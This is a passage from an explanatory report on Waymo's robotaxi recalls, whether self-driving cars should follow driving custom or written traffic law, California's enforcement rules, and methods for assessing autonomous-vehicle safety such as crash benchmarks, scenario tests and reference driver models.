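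Those features already existed, but they misfired only after a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. It linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December.

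Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, which mounts cameras on its buses, recorded a 20th citation on December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a district letter describing a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026 and that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while school buses were running.

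In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), so the fault Waymo identified is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At least one illegal pass happened because a remote assistant gave wrong information. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

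### Officers and closed lanes

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026) reports that a car could stop correctly at the officer's signal and then fail to stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

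The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, without collisions or injuries. In a separate encounter, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder while trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing all lanes with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide.

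In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a rolling roadblock for the first time and not knowing what it was. Hogan slowed down anyway, because drivers were obviously not meant to overtake a police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on. The Waymo did not apply this sensible, cautious default.

### Did assertiveness cause these failures?

Nothing published so far establishes that the change of driving style caused these problems. The recall report on school buses does not mention it, and the accounts of the two November recalls point to other causes. With the hand signals, the car seems to have lost track of an instruction once it could no longer see the person who gave it. An earlier recall over freeway construction zones even suggests that caution can cause trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives as one cause that the cars were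 "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which means the software steered them into one danger while avoiding another.

The school-bus failure comes closest to supporting the critics. The software misjudged the balance between the harm of blocking a bus and the duty to stay put. Ludwick's delivery-truck example involves the same kind of trade-off, between obstructing traffic and crossing a line. The faulty release also spread in the same weeks that people noticed bolder driving. But a software release contains many changes, and the fault lay in predicting what others would do. An outsider cannot tell whether Waymo's engineers made the cars more reluctant to block traffic in general or whether one prediction error triggered one old feature.

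In both the bus and hand-signal failures, the car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. A rule that it must stay stopped until the bus folds its stop arm, or until an officer waves it on, would have prevented both failures but added some delay.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People may also take advantage of a reliably cautious car. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the urban planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball, models crossing the street as a game of chicken. A pedestrian facing a human driver holds back partly because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. Self-driving cars will avoid such risks, so pedestrians can step out with impunity. Millard-Ball concludes that neighborhoods may become better for walking, but that the cars will be at a disadvantage in cities, which may slow their adoption.

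To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting and considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds, or about 12 days. Stepping out is then the better choice if the car fails to stop less than once in 100,000 times. If human drivers fail once in 1,000 times, stepping out loses the pedestrian 1,000 seconds on average, so waiting is better. If a robotaxi fails once in a million times, the average loss is one second, which is less than the wait. Someone who considers being hit a thousand times worse should wait for the robotaxi too, so the prediction depends on how sure people feel that the car will stop and how much they fear being hit.

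Assertive driving does little to deter pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will stop for them. To deter them, the car would have to be programmed to hit someone now and then, and no developer will accept that. Accelerating as soon as a person has cleared the bumper saves a second or two and may startle people, but the car will still stop if somebody stands in front of it. Assertiveness works better between two cars at the example gap, because the self-driving car can creep forward and still back out.

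The model's premise that pedestrians can reasonably trust self-driving cars to stop has held up. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. There is much less support for its prediction that pedestrians will exploit that trust. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a human driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who met the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The encounters went smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. But these people were meeting the car for the first time, and they would have to learn to exploit it. The family in The Halting Problem waved the car on instead of taking advantage of it.

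The Wall Street Journal's account suggests that some drivers learned they could count on a Waymo to let them in, but it doesn't indicate how many. San Francisco would be a natural place to study this, since robotaxis have worked there for years and people can recognize them. Researchers could film the same crossings each year and compare how close Waymos and human-driven cars are when people step out in front of them. If the difference in distance grew over the years, that would support Millard-Ball, while a difference that stayed near zero would suggest that habit and manners matter more than calculation.

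### Where each side is right

The case for caution is strongest where a person outside a car could get hurt and the wait is short. A stopped school bus is the clearest example, followed by an officer's raised hand and a family at the curb. The law or common sense already requires stopping in these cases, and a car that leaves early saves perhaps half a minute.

The case for assertiveness is strongest when vehicles meet at low speed, as at a four-way stop or the gap in the example, because a car can test the other driver and still back off. It is also strong when the delay falls on someone else. Standing still keeps a robotaxi's passengers safe, but if the car holds up an ambulance, a patient can die, and crash statistics would not include that death.

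Much city driving falls between these cases, such as turning left through a stream of pedestrians or pulling out past a delivery truck. Injury statistics will not soon show whether caution or assertiveness is safer in those situations. If Waymo ran a more assertive version on half its fleet and a more cautious one on the other half, it would take more than three years to reliably detect a 25% difference in injury crash rates, at 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

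More common events would give an answer much sooner. The company could compare how often cars running each software version stand still for more than a minute with traffic behind them, and how often they make other drivers brake hard or swerve. It already installs updates in stages, so cars with old and new software share the same streets for days at a time. If it assigned the versions at random and published the two rates, a few weeks of driving could show how much each increase in assertiveness reduces delay and how many near misses it adds.

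## May a self-driving car follow custom against the written rule?

A Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck does what most drivers would do, but it breaks a traffic rule. At the example gap, no rule gives either car priority, so drivers can follow custom without breaking one. In other situations the rule is clear but people routinely ignore it, and developers have to decide whether their cars will too.

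### A stopped truck and a double yellow line

Section 21460 of the California Vehicle Code prohibits driving to the left of a double yellow line. Its exceptions cover turns, such as a left turn into a driveway, but not a blocked lane. Drivers cross anyway to get around an obstruction when the other side is clear. If a truck unloads for five minutes and six cars a minute arrive behind it, a robotaxi that does not cross can hold up 30 cars for an average of two and a half minutes. Some of those drivers will overtake the robotaxi and the truck together, which keeps them on the wrong side of the road for longer than passing the truck alone would.

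German courts have been more lenient. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) cites rulings by the appeal court in Hamm, published in 1957 and 1960, that let drivers cross a solid line to pass a stopped or parked vehicle if this endangered nobody. But according to the same source, where a road is too narrow to overtake without crossing the solid line, the driver in front may rely on nobody overtaking. A car that crosses the line there could surprise a driver who was legally entitled not to expect it.

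### The Pittsburgh left

In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, and the first oncoming driver waits to let them. Pennsylvania's vehicle code requires a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be a hazard. If the oncoming driver does wait, the turn arguably breaks no rule, because a car that stays stopped is not a hazard. But a driver who turns only on the assumption that the oncoming driver will wait does break the rule.

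On a street without a turning lane, a car waiting to turn left blocks the cars behind it. Suppose the green light lasts 30 seconds and one car can cross every 2 seconds. If the turning car finds no gap until the end, it can keep 14 others from crossing, while letting it go first delays the oncoming drivers by perhaps 3 seconds. But a car that turns first also crosses the side street's crosswalk just as pedestrians, who have not agreed to wait, may be setting off.

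A self-driving car can accommodate the Pittsburgh left without practicing it. When it faces a driver waiting to turn left, it can start a second late and give way if that driver goes. This is lawful, and it avoids hitting someone who counted on the courtesy. When the self-driving car is turning left, it can wait until the oncoming driver has clearly held back and the crosswalk is empty. It will sometimes miss its chance to turn and delay the cars behind it, but it won't turn in front of a visitor who doesn't know the custom.

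### Rolling through an empty stop sign

The law clearly requires drivers to stop at stop signs even if nobody else is there, but many people slow to walking pace, look around and continue. Tesla built this habit into Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, and in January 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars to remove it.

According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the function worked only at all-way stops where every road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If the software had a clear view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, the car could go through at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla knew of no crash that the function had caused, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue. After meetings with NHTSA, the company still agreed to disable the function with a software update.

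The function had about as many safeguards as a rolling stop could have, so NHTSA's response left little room for self-driving cars to follow this custom. NHTSA was probably right, because a full stop barely delays other road users. A car that brakes from 5.6 mph to a stop and speeds up again, both at 2 m/s², loses about 1.3 seconds, plus the time it stands still. If the software has missed a child, stopping gives it another chance to detect them. But Tesla did not contest NHTSA's position, so no court decided whether a car with cameras on every side needs to stop as a human driver does.

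### Onto the sidewalk, or backward

On a narrow street, a driver may put two wheels on the sidewalk to let a truck or an ambulance squeeze past. Section 21663 of the California Vehicle Code forbids driving on a sidewalk except to enter or leave adjacent property. The British Highway Code has a similar ban but makes an exception for emergencies. California does allow drivers to reverse when they can do so with reasonable safety. The law therefore doesn't prevent a self-driving car from reversing out of the example gap, although its sensors and software must be able to handle the maneuver.

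A refusal may delay a delivery van by only a minute or so, but it may do much more harm to a patient in an ambulance. California also requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road and stop for an emergency vehicle, which may not leave enough room on a very narrow street. The driver then has to choose between keeping off the sidewalk and clearing the way. Driving onto the sidewalk could endanger someone there with a wheelchair or a stroller.

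*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a related conflict, in which a self-driving car must decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass or keep its lane until the line becomes dashed. The car's preferences depend on the legal context rather than on one fixed ranking of outcomes, so the duty to yield can override the duty to stay in lane. A developer can apply the same idea to driving onto the sidewalk, but the car would also need to be very sure that nobody is on it.

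### The case for custom

Supporters of following custom can point out that in a case like the ambulance, the car may be unable to obey every rule. They also argue that a rule's purpose should guide how strictly a car applies it. A double yellow line is meant to prevent head-on collisions, and passing a parked truck at low speed with a long clear view ahead does not threaten that purpose. Waiting behind the truck may even make such collisions more likely if the drivers behind lose patience.

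Other people also plan around what drivers normally do. Someone making a Pittsburgh left expects the oncoming car to hold back, and a driver following closely may expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign. These expectations are a good reason for software to predict the custom and leave room for it, but a weaker reason to follow it, because people are not always entitled to the behavior they predict. For example, the driver who follows too closely should keep more distance.

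The argument is therefore strongest for the truck and the ambulance, where obeying the written rule greatly burdens others and the car can check for the danger the rule guards against, but it hardly supports the rolling stop.

### The case for the text

A developer who lets its cars bend a traffic rule makes that choice for the whole fleet, while a human driver decides for one car in one situation. Suppose each of 3,000 robotaxis crosses a double yellow line once a day, and one crossing in 100,000 ends in a collision. The fleet would cause about 11 collisions a year, all resulting from one company's decision. At the same risk per crossing, a person who crosses once a week for 50 years would make 2,600 crossings, and only about one such driver in 38 would ever cause a collision.

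Copying the same software to every car also copies its mistakes. If the software misjudges how far a car can see past a tall truck, every car will make that error until an update fixes it. An exception needs a trigger, which can misfire, as Waymo's did with the stopped school buses.

Unelected engineers choose these exceptions, which often put people outside the car at risk. A rolling stop saves the passengers time, but if it goes wrong, a pedestrian is more likely than they are to get hurt. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes says people hold the cars accountable through their obedience to traffic law. He says some in the industry think a self-driving car should speed because the drivers around it do, and he disagrees.

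Some self-driving cars break rules without weighing whether an exception is justified. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 20 self-driving systems for violations in a national competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads with simulated traffic added. 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, including double yellow lines in some cases. The paper suggests that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects and leave out who has legal priority. Such software cannot make a justified exception to a priority rule because it does not represent the rule. Software trained on recordings of human driving can have the same defect if its developers do not separate drivers' bad habits from their good ones.

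Residents notice such violations. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes one person who reports a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, running a stop sign. Another describes a driverless car that went around a fire truck and parked in a bus stop. These comments come from people who chose to complain, so they do not show what the wider public thinks, but they make it doubtful that driving like everyone else will automatically win people over.

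### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked experts about such conflicts. They invited 35 people and interviewed 18, of whom 12 worked in universities and 6 in industry. The study lists seven participants in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, psychology and safety testing, but only one of them specialized in the legal side of automated driving.

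In online interviews planned for 45 to 60 minutes, the experts first answered open questions about what a self-driving car should consider when it plans a maneuver. The researchers coded the answers separately, then compared their results and settled their differences. They sorted the reasons into 13 categories:

- Six concern society: compliance with regulations, social legitimacy, fairness, adaptation to local norms, environmental responsibility and acceptance by users and the public.
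- Four concern the drive itself: minimizing risk, managing interactions with people, efficiency and comfort.
- Three concern control of the vehicle: continuous monitoring, handing control back to a driver, and whether that driver is alert enough to take it.

The experts then watched a video in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the other lane is empty for now, and the passenger has an important meeting. The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Some experts also volunteered what the car should do.

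Only the legal specialist said the car should stay behind the cyclist, while six others are cited as saying it should overtake. They argued that following would frustrate people, make the cyclist uncomfortable or create risks by disrupting traffic. One expert thought staying behind was safer and another thought it was more dangerous, so concern for safety could support either action. A safety consultant would let a car exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when strict compliance adds risk, but would not let it copy local drivers who ignore the rules at roundabouts. A British consultant pointed out that in the UK a driver may cross the line to pass a cyclist riding below 10 mph, so the conflict may not exist there.

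The six-to-one count does not show how the whole sample would vote, because the main questions asked for predictions and many experts never said what the car should do. Suryana and colleagues also describe one participant both as a supporter of overtaking and as an advocate of strict rule-following. Five participants expected the human driver to take over and pass the cyclist, which is impossible in a robotaxi. The sample included no regulators.

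The video also leaves out how far ahead the car can see, which is the most important fact. Suppose the car drives at 25 mph, the cyclist rides at half that speed, and the car has to gain 30 m to get past. Passing takes about 5.4 seconds, during which the car covers 60 m. An oncoming car at the same speed covers another 60 m, so the road must be clear for at least 120 m. Road authorities usually paint double yellow lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake, and an oncoming lane that is empty at the moment does not show that the car can see far enough here.

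The researchers derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. Where strict compliance would conflict with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should take the practical course as long as it remains fully safe. Compliance is still the default, and departures need tight limits and a justification. Most developers could agree to these guidelines, but the guidelines don't specify how much delay justifies crossing a line, or who decides.

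### Exceptions that human drivers already have

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, a group from Ford and Stanford that includes Gerdes, give a stricter answer. They argue that the law already contains the exceptions a self-driving car needs, because courts and legislatures have spent a century working out what drivers owe each other. The car should follow these principles:

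- It owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set a traffic rule aside only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful action would work, following the rule would do more harm, and nobody else's safety suffers.
- Otherwise it obeys explicit rules.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, with words such as "practicable", it may choose the maneuver that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

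The second principle comes from the necessity defense, under which a defendant admits breaking a law but argues that doing so was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. In Florida, the danger must be real and imminent, and the defendant must not have caused it intentionally. Crossing a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist meets this test if no other car is coming, but breaking a rule because a passenger is late or a line of drivers is annoyed does not.

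Whether the car may cross the center line to pass the delivery truck depends on the wording of the local code. Some codes allow drivers to cross it to avoid an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues would let the software count a double-parked vehicle as one. California's rule on double yellow lines has no such wording, so by their principles the car should wait there, though human drivers don't. The car may not make a rolling stop anywhere, or mount the sidewalk unless a collision is imminent. Reversing requires judgment, so the car may do it. The car may make a Pittsburgh left once the oncoming driver has clearly given way.

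If developers think a rule does nothing for safety and holds up traffic, the group wants them to take it up with regulators instead of programming around it. The advantage is that a change in the law would change how every compliant car drives. But a legislature may take years to add an exception for delivery trucks, and until then the cars keep blocking streets. The ambulance on a narrow street is also a hard case, because the patient may be in imminent danger even when no collision is imminent.

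Engineers can already write such exceptions into software. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that stores each traffic rule with layers of exceptions. A base rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception lets the car cross it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. An inspector could read that exception and object to it, which is much harder with a habit that a neural network has learned.

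In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that companies declare what their cars do when ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions, temporary street conditions or people's safety. Companies would demonstrate that behavior in tests and give the public a plain-language version of the declaration. Tsipursky also wants limits on what remote staff may authorize and a log of each decision. Publishing the exceptions would answer much of the complaint that unelected designers choose them in private, provided a regulator could also reject them.

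### Who answers for the violation

Until recently, Californian officers could cite only a licensed driver for a moving violation, so the Waymo that made the illegal U-turn in San Bruno got no ticket. They could always ticket a driverless car for parking, because parking tickets are issued to the vehicle. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo driving around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield.

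Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to send a self-driving car's manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance" when the car commits a moving violation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the procedure in April. In the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV spokesman says the manufacturer is responsible because it is the one that can correct the car's behavior. The DMV reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what the company has to fix.

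A notice carries no fine, according to the car blog Wheelfront, which compares it to a formal complaint. But KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations can lead to gradually stronger measures, up to the loss of the company's permit. The department may also limit a fleet's size, its speed, or where it drives.

The freeway ban on Waymo shows that the department will restrict a large operator. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban is a far heavier penalty than any traffic ticket, and it applies to the whole fleet.

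The system of notices puts pressure on companies that choose custom over the written rule. Police seldom see a person cross a double yellow line to pass a truck, and an officer who does may let it go. A fleet programmed to cross the line will do so in front of officers repeatedly, and the company can lose its permit for repeated noncompliance. It would have to change the software or persuade the department that the exception is reasonable, a discussion that Gerdes and his colleagues want to see happen.

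Notices alone would make companies too cautious, because officers don't issue them to a car that waits lawfully behind a truck for five minutes. The new regulations partly correct for this by requiring companies to report when their vehicles become immobilized. They also let local emergency officials order a fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. If that works, fewer robotaxis will have to choose between driving onto the sidewalk and blocking an ambulance.

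## Assessing safety by crashes, scenarios and reference drivers

Before a regulator lifts a freeway ban or accepts an exception for delivery trucks, it needs evidence of how safely the cars drive. Companies usually offer crash rates compared with those of human drivers, results from test scenarios, and comparisons with a reference driver model, which is a computed standard of how a competent human would respond in a conflict. Engineers developed these methods to study collisions, so they record much less of what usually goes wrong at the example gap, where nobody moves or two cars touch at walking pace.

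### Matching the human benchmark

A crash rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for humans doing the same kind of driving. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet with 2 injury crashes per million miles has a rate 25% higher than that average. But if the fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average 3.4, and the fleet's rate is 41% lower.

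*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* therefore uses police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road, in the places where Waymo's cars operate. Waymo (2025) also publishes the miles and expected crashes for a "dynamic benchmark", which accounts for where within a city its cars drive most.

The matching accounts for roads and areas but not for how often cars must negotiate right-of-way. A car probably meets oncoming drivers between parked cars much more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and even within one city the benchmark measures crashes per mile, not per encounter at a bottleneck. A fleet could therefore lower its crash rate by routing cars away from narrow streets, without getting any better at negotiating.

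### Contacts too light to compare

Two human drivers who scrape mirrors at the gap may drive on without a police report, but a robotaxi company must report many such contacts to the federal regulator. In an earlier version of its safety data, Waymo classed 45% of its reported crashes as having a speed change of less than 1 mph, ranging from 42% in Phoenix to 51% in Austin. The company says it cannot yet compare these crashes with human ones with much confidence.

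When two cars of equal weight collide without bouncing apart, each one's speed changes by half of their closing speed. Any such contact at a closing speed below 2 mph changes each car's speed by less than 1 mph and so falls into this group. A car that creeps forward at 1 m/s (about 2.2 mph) and touches a stationary one is just above the limit. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the contacts that happen while cars edge around each other, as well as standoffs, which are not crashes.

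Trends in light contacts are also hard to follow because the federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, and counts from before and after may not be comparable.

### How many miles are enough

For rarer and more serious events, a fleet must drive farther before its record is good evidence of how often they happen. If an event happens on average once in *X* miles, the chance of driving *M* miles without one is about e^(−*M*/*X*). This falls to 5% when *M*/*X* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If a fleet drives 3*X* miles without the event, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the event is rarer than one in *X* miles. If the event happens once, the fleet needs about 4.7*X* miles to support the same conclusion, and if it happens twice, about 6.3*X*.

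*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues that the engineering society SAE published in April 2026, cites an estimate of one police-reported crash per half a million miles of American driving. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected over about 220.6 million miles, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 50 expected crashes, or one per 4.4 million miles. The last row of the table uses the target in the paper that introduced RSS, a thousandth of the human rate of fatal accidents. The paper gives a distance of 30 billion miles, in which a car that safe would have one fatal accident on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the target takes three times that distance.

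| Event | Rate to beat | Miles without one | Time at 4 million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crash | 1 in 0.5 million miles | 1.5 million | Under 3 days |
| Serious-injury crash | 1 in 4.4 million miles | 13.2 million | Over 3 weeks |
| Fatal accident, at a thousandth of the human rate | 1 in 30 billion miles | 90 billion | About 430 years |

Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes over 220.6 million miles. With only three events, the true average over that distance could be as high as 7.75, which is still 84% below the 50 expected of human drivers. The human figure is also uncertain, which widens the margin of error, but the conclusion that serious crashes are much rarer than with human drivers is secure.

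The same arithmetic would give a quick answer at bottlenecks if anyone knew how often human drivers' cars touch there. Suppose a car meets an oncoming driver at a narrow gap once every 20 miles, and cars driven by people touch in one of every 20,000 such meetings. That is one contact per 400,000 miles, so a fleet could show it was better by driving 1.2 million miles without one, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two days. But the 20,000 is invented, and neither police reports nor the other crash data Waymo uses as benchmarks contain the real figure.

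### Specifying a bottleneck

In a scenario test, engineers describe a situation, run the driving software through it in simulation or on a test track, and check the outcome. They do not have to wait for the situation to occur on the road.

To turn the example gap into a test scenario, designers first set the width of the street. If the street is 8 m wide and parked cars take up 2.1 m on each side, the remaining 3.8 m is enough for one car that is 2.1 m wide including its mirrors, but not for two. They also choose how long the narrow part is, where a car could pull in, how fast each car is going and how far apart in time the cars would arrive. Almost any software will wait if the oncoming car would arrive 4 seconds earlier, but if the difference is half a second, either car could reasonably go. Finally, they decide how the other driver behaves.

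The number of possible test scenarios multiplies with each added variable, a problem engineers call "parameter explosion". Five widths, five lengths, six speeds for each of two cars, 13 differences in arrival time and four kinds of driver make 46,800 combinations, without including rain or cyclists. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo handles this. The company groups scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and aims to cover many groups instead of every combination within each. It finds the scenarios by working through possible combinations of road users and maneuvers, then checks the list against crash databases, recordings of human near-crashes and its own road tests.

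Most of the sensor data comes from a closed track, where staff act out an encounter at safe distances. Engineers can change the other vehicle's speed or position in simulation to make the encounter more urgent. They create scenarios entirely in simulation if staging them would be too dangerous or impractical.

Waymo's software passes if it does at least as well as a reference driver on two measures, the number of collisions and the number of events likely to cause serious injury. It must do this within each group, and also for all vehicles combined and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined, so that good results in one kind of conflict cannot hide bad ones in another.

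The test covers only conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action. The collision count excludes impacts that happen while the Waymo is stationary. Kusano and colleagues also do not estimate the risk that a third vehicle runs into a Waymo that has stopped or changed lanes to avoid the original conflict, because they say this would require predicting how other people behave. Their choice is reasonable for a test of emergency braking, but the count would exclude a collision in which a robotaxi stops in the middle of a bottleneck and is scraped by the car it was blocking.

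### Opponents that do not respond

The other driver's behavior is the hardest part of the test to get right. The simplest method is to replay a recorded path. If the recorded driver went through the gap at 5 m/s while another car waited, the replayed driver does the same whatever the tested car does. The tested car then always passes if it waits, even if its software would wait forever. Creeping forward, which gives real drivers a reason to brake, only brings the two cars closer together. If the recorded driver instead pulled in to give way, the tested car always passes if it goes, even if its software takes the gap without checking.

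When the other driver follows a recorded path, the result depends on the recording and not on how well the software negotiates, so the test is not a valid measure of negotiation. It still fairly tests whether the car can withdraw when someone refuses to yield. A replayed path is also less of a problem when testing a sudden lane change, which may be over before the other driver could react. Zhang, Guang and colleagues had to accept this limit when they tested their narrow-road planner against recorded cars.

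In a simulation with responsive agents, software also drives the other car. The simulator updates both cars' positions at short intervals, for example ten times a second, gives each driving program what it could see from its car, and lets each choose its next movement. The other car's program can follow a written rule, such as "yield if the other car will reach the gap at least a second earlier". It can also weigh its own delay against the tested car's, as in models that use social value orientation, or it can be a network trained on recorded driving. If the tested car creeps forward, the other program's estimate of who will arrive first changes, and it may brake. Killing and colleagues trained their narrow-street software in this kind of simulation.

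The result then depends on how realistically the simulated opponent drives. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a driver model from the literature by training it on each of 3,279 human lane changes in moderately heavy highway traffic, then putting it into the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. Networks trained on large collections of recorded driving can handle more kinds of situations, but the recordings contain few near-crashes, so the networks may behave least like people in near-crashes, where realistic behavior matters most.

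If simulated drivers yield in 95% of encounters when the tested car creeps forward, but real drivers yield in 80%, the car would have to back off four times as often on the street as in the simulation. A planner that backs off slightly late would also hit someone more often. A developer can reduce this risk by running the same planner against opponents who yield readily, rarely and never, and by using video of real bottlenecks to check that the simulated drivers go first about as often as people do at each difference in arrival time.

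Even with a realistic opponent in the simulation, engineers must define what counts as a pass. A test that counts only collisions would pass two responsive cars that wait for each other until the simulation ends.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver in these tests is called NIEON, for a driver who is non-impaired with eyes always on the conflict. No such person exists, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The comparison works as follows:

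1. The simulation runs Waymo's own software until another road user does something surprising. The reference driver takes over at that point, with the same position and speed.
2. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. At the gap, a driver might first believe that an oncoming car is pulling in, and then see that it is coming through.
3. A formula converts the time between those two moments into a response time. Waymo fitted it to crashes and near-crashes of unimpaired people who had their eyes on the road. The faster the evidence builds up, the faster the response.
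4. The simulation tries braking, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right. Braking reaches its maximum of 8.3 m/s² in about 0.28 seconds. The best of the three outcomes counts, although a person would have had to choose one.
5. If the cars still collide, a further model estimates the chance of a serious injury from the impact.

Scanlon and colleagues applied this to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them, and Waymo's software replaced one of the drivers in the 72 that suited its cars and map. In 16 cases, someone else's actions forced the software to take urgent evasive action. The software prevented 12 of these collisions and the reference driver prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and the reference driver by 84%.

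A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance, though Waymo's software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. The result is good evidence that the software reacts at least as well as an attentive person in this kind of emergency. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the cases all come from one suburban city.

### Why the reference driver cannot say who should go first

The reference driver starts from the position the tested car was in when the conflict began. Suppose a robotaxi enters the bottleneck although an oncoming driver was clearly there first, and the oncoming driver keeps coming. The reference driver also starts inside the bottleneck, and brakes. If the robotaxi brakes equally well, it matches the benchmark. The comparison is designed to measure only how well the car reacts, not the bad decision that made the reaction necessary.

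The roles in the test do not settle right-of-way either. Scanlon and colleagues call the party whose first surprising action led to the conflict the "initiator" and the other the "responder", a distinction they describe as "orthogonal" to responsibility, right-of-way and fault. The roles are usually clear at a stop sign, but less so when two drivers each believe the other is yielding, because each surprises the other. Google's 2016 collision with the bus arguably falls outside the test, which covers conflicts that other people start, because from the bus driver's point of view the car made the surprising move by pulling out.

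Low speed also makes the test uninformative. At 5 m/s, the reference driver's braking stops a car in about 2.2 m, or 7.2 m if the response takes a second, so the reference driver can easily avoid a crash in nearly every encounter at the gap. Kusano and colleagues see no need to oversample scenarios that the reference driver passes easily, because the self-driving car would get the same result. That is sensible for measuring emergency skill, but it gives ordinary bottlenecks low priority.

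In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver). Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. It treats a driver as acting to keep surprise low. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly its apparent size grows. It then generates many paths the vehicle might take, favoring those that follow the rules of the road. Surprise accumulates as events depart from these expectations, and the simulated driver makes a new plan when surprise passes a threshold. In choosing the plan, it weighs progress, lane position, smoothness, safety margins and the severity of any collision.

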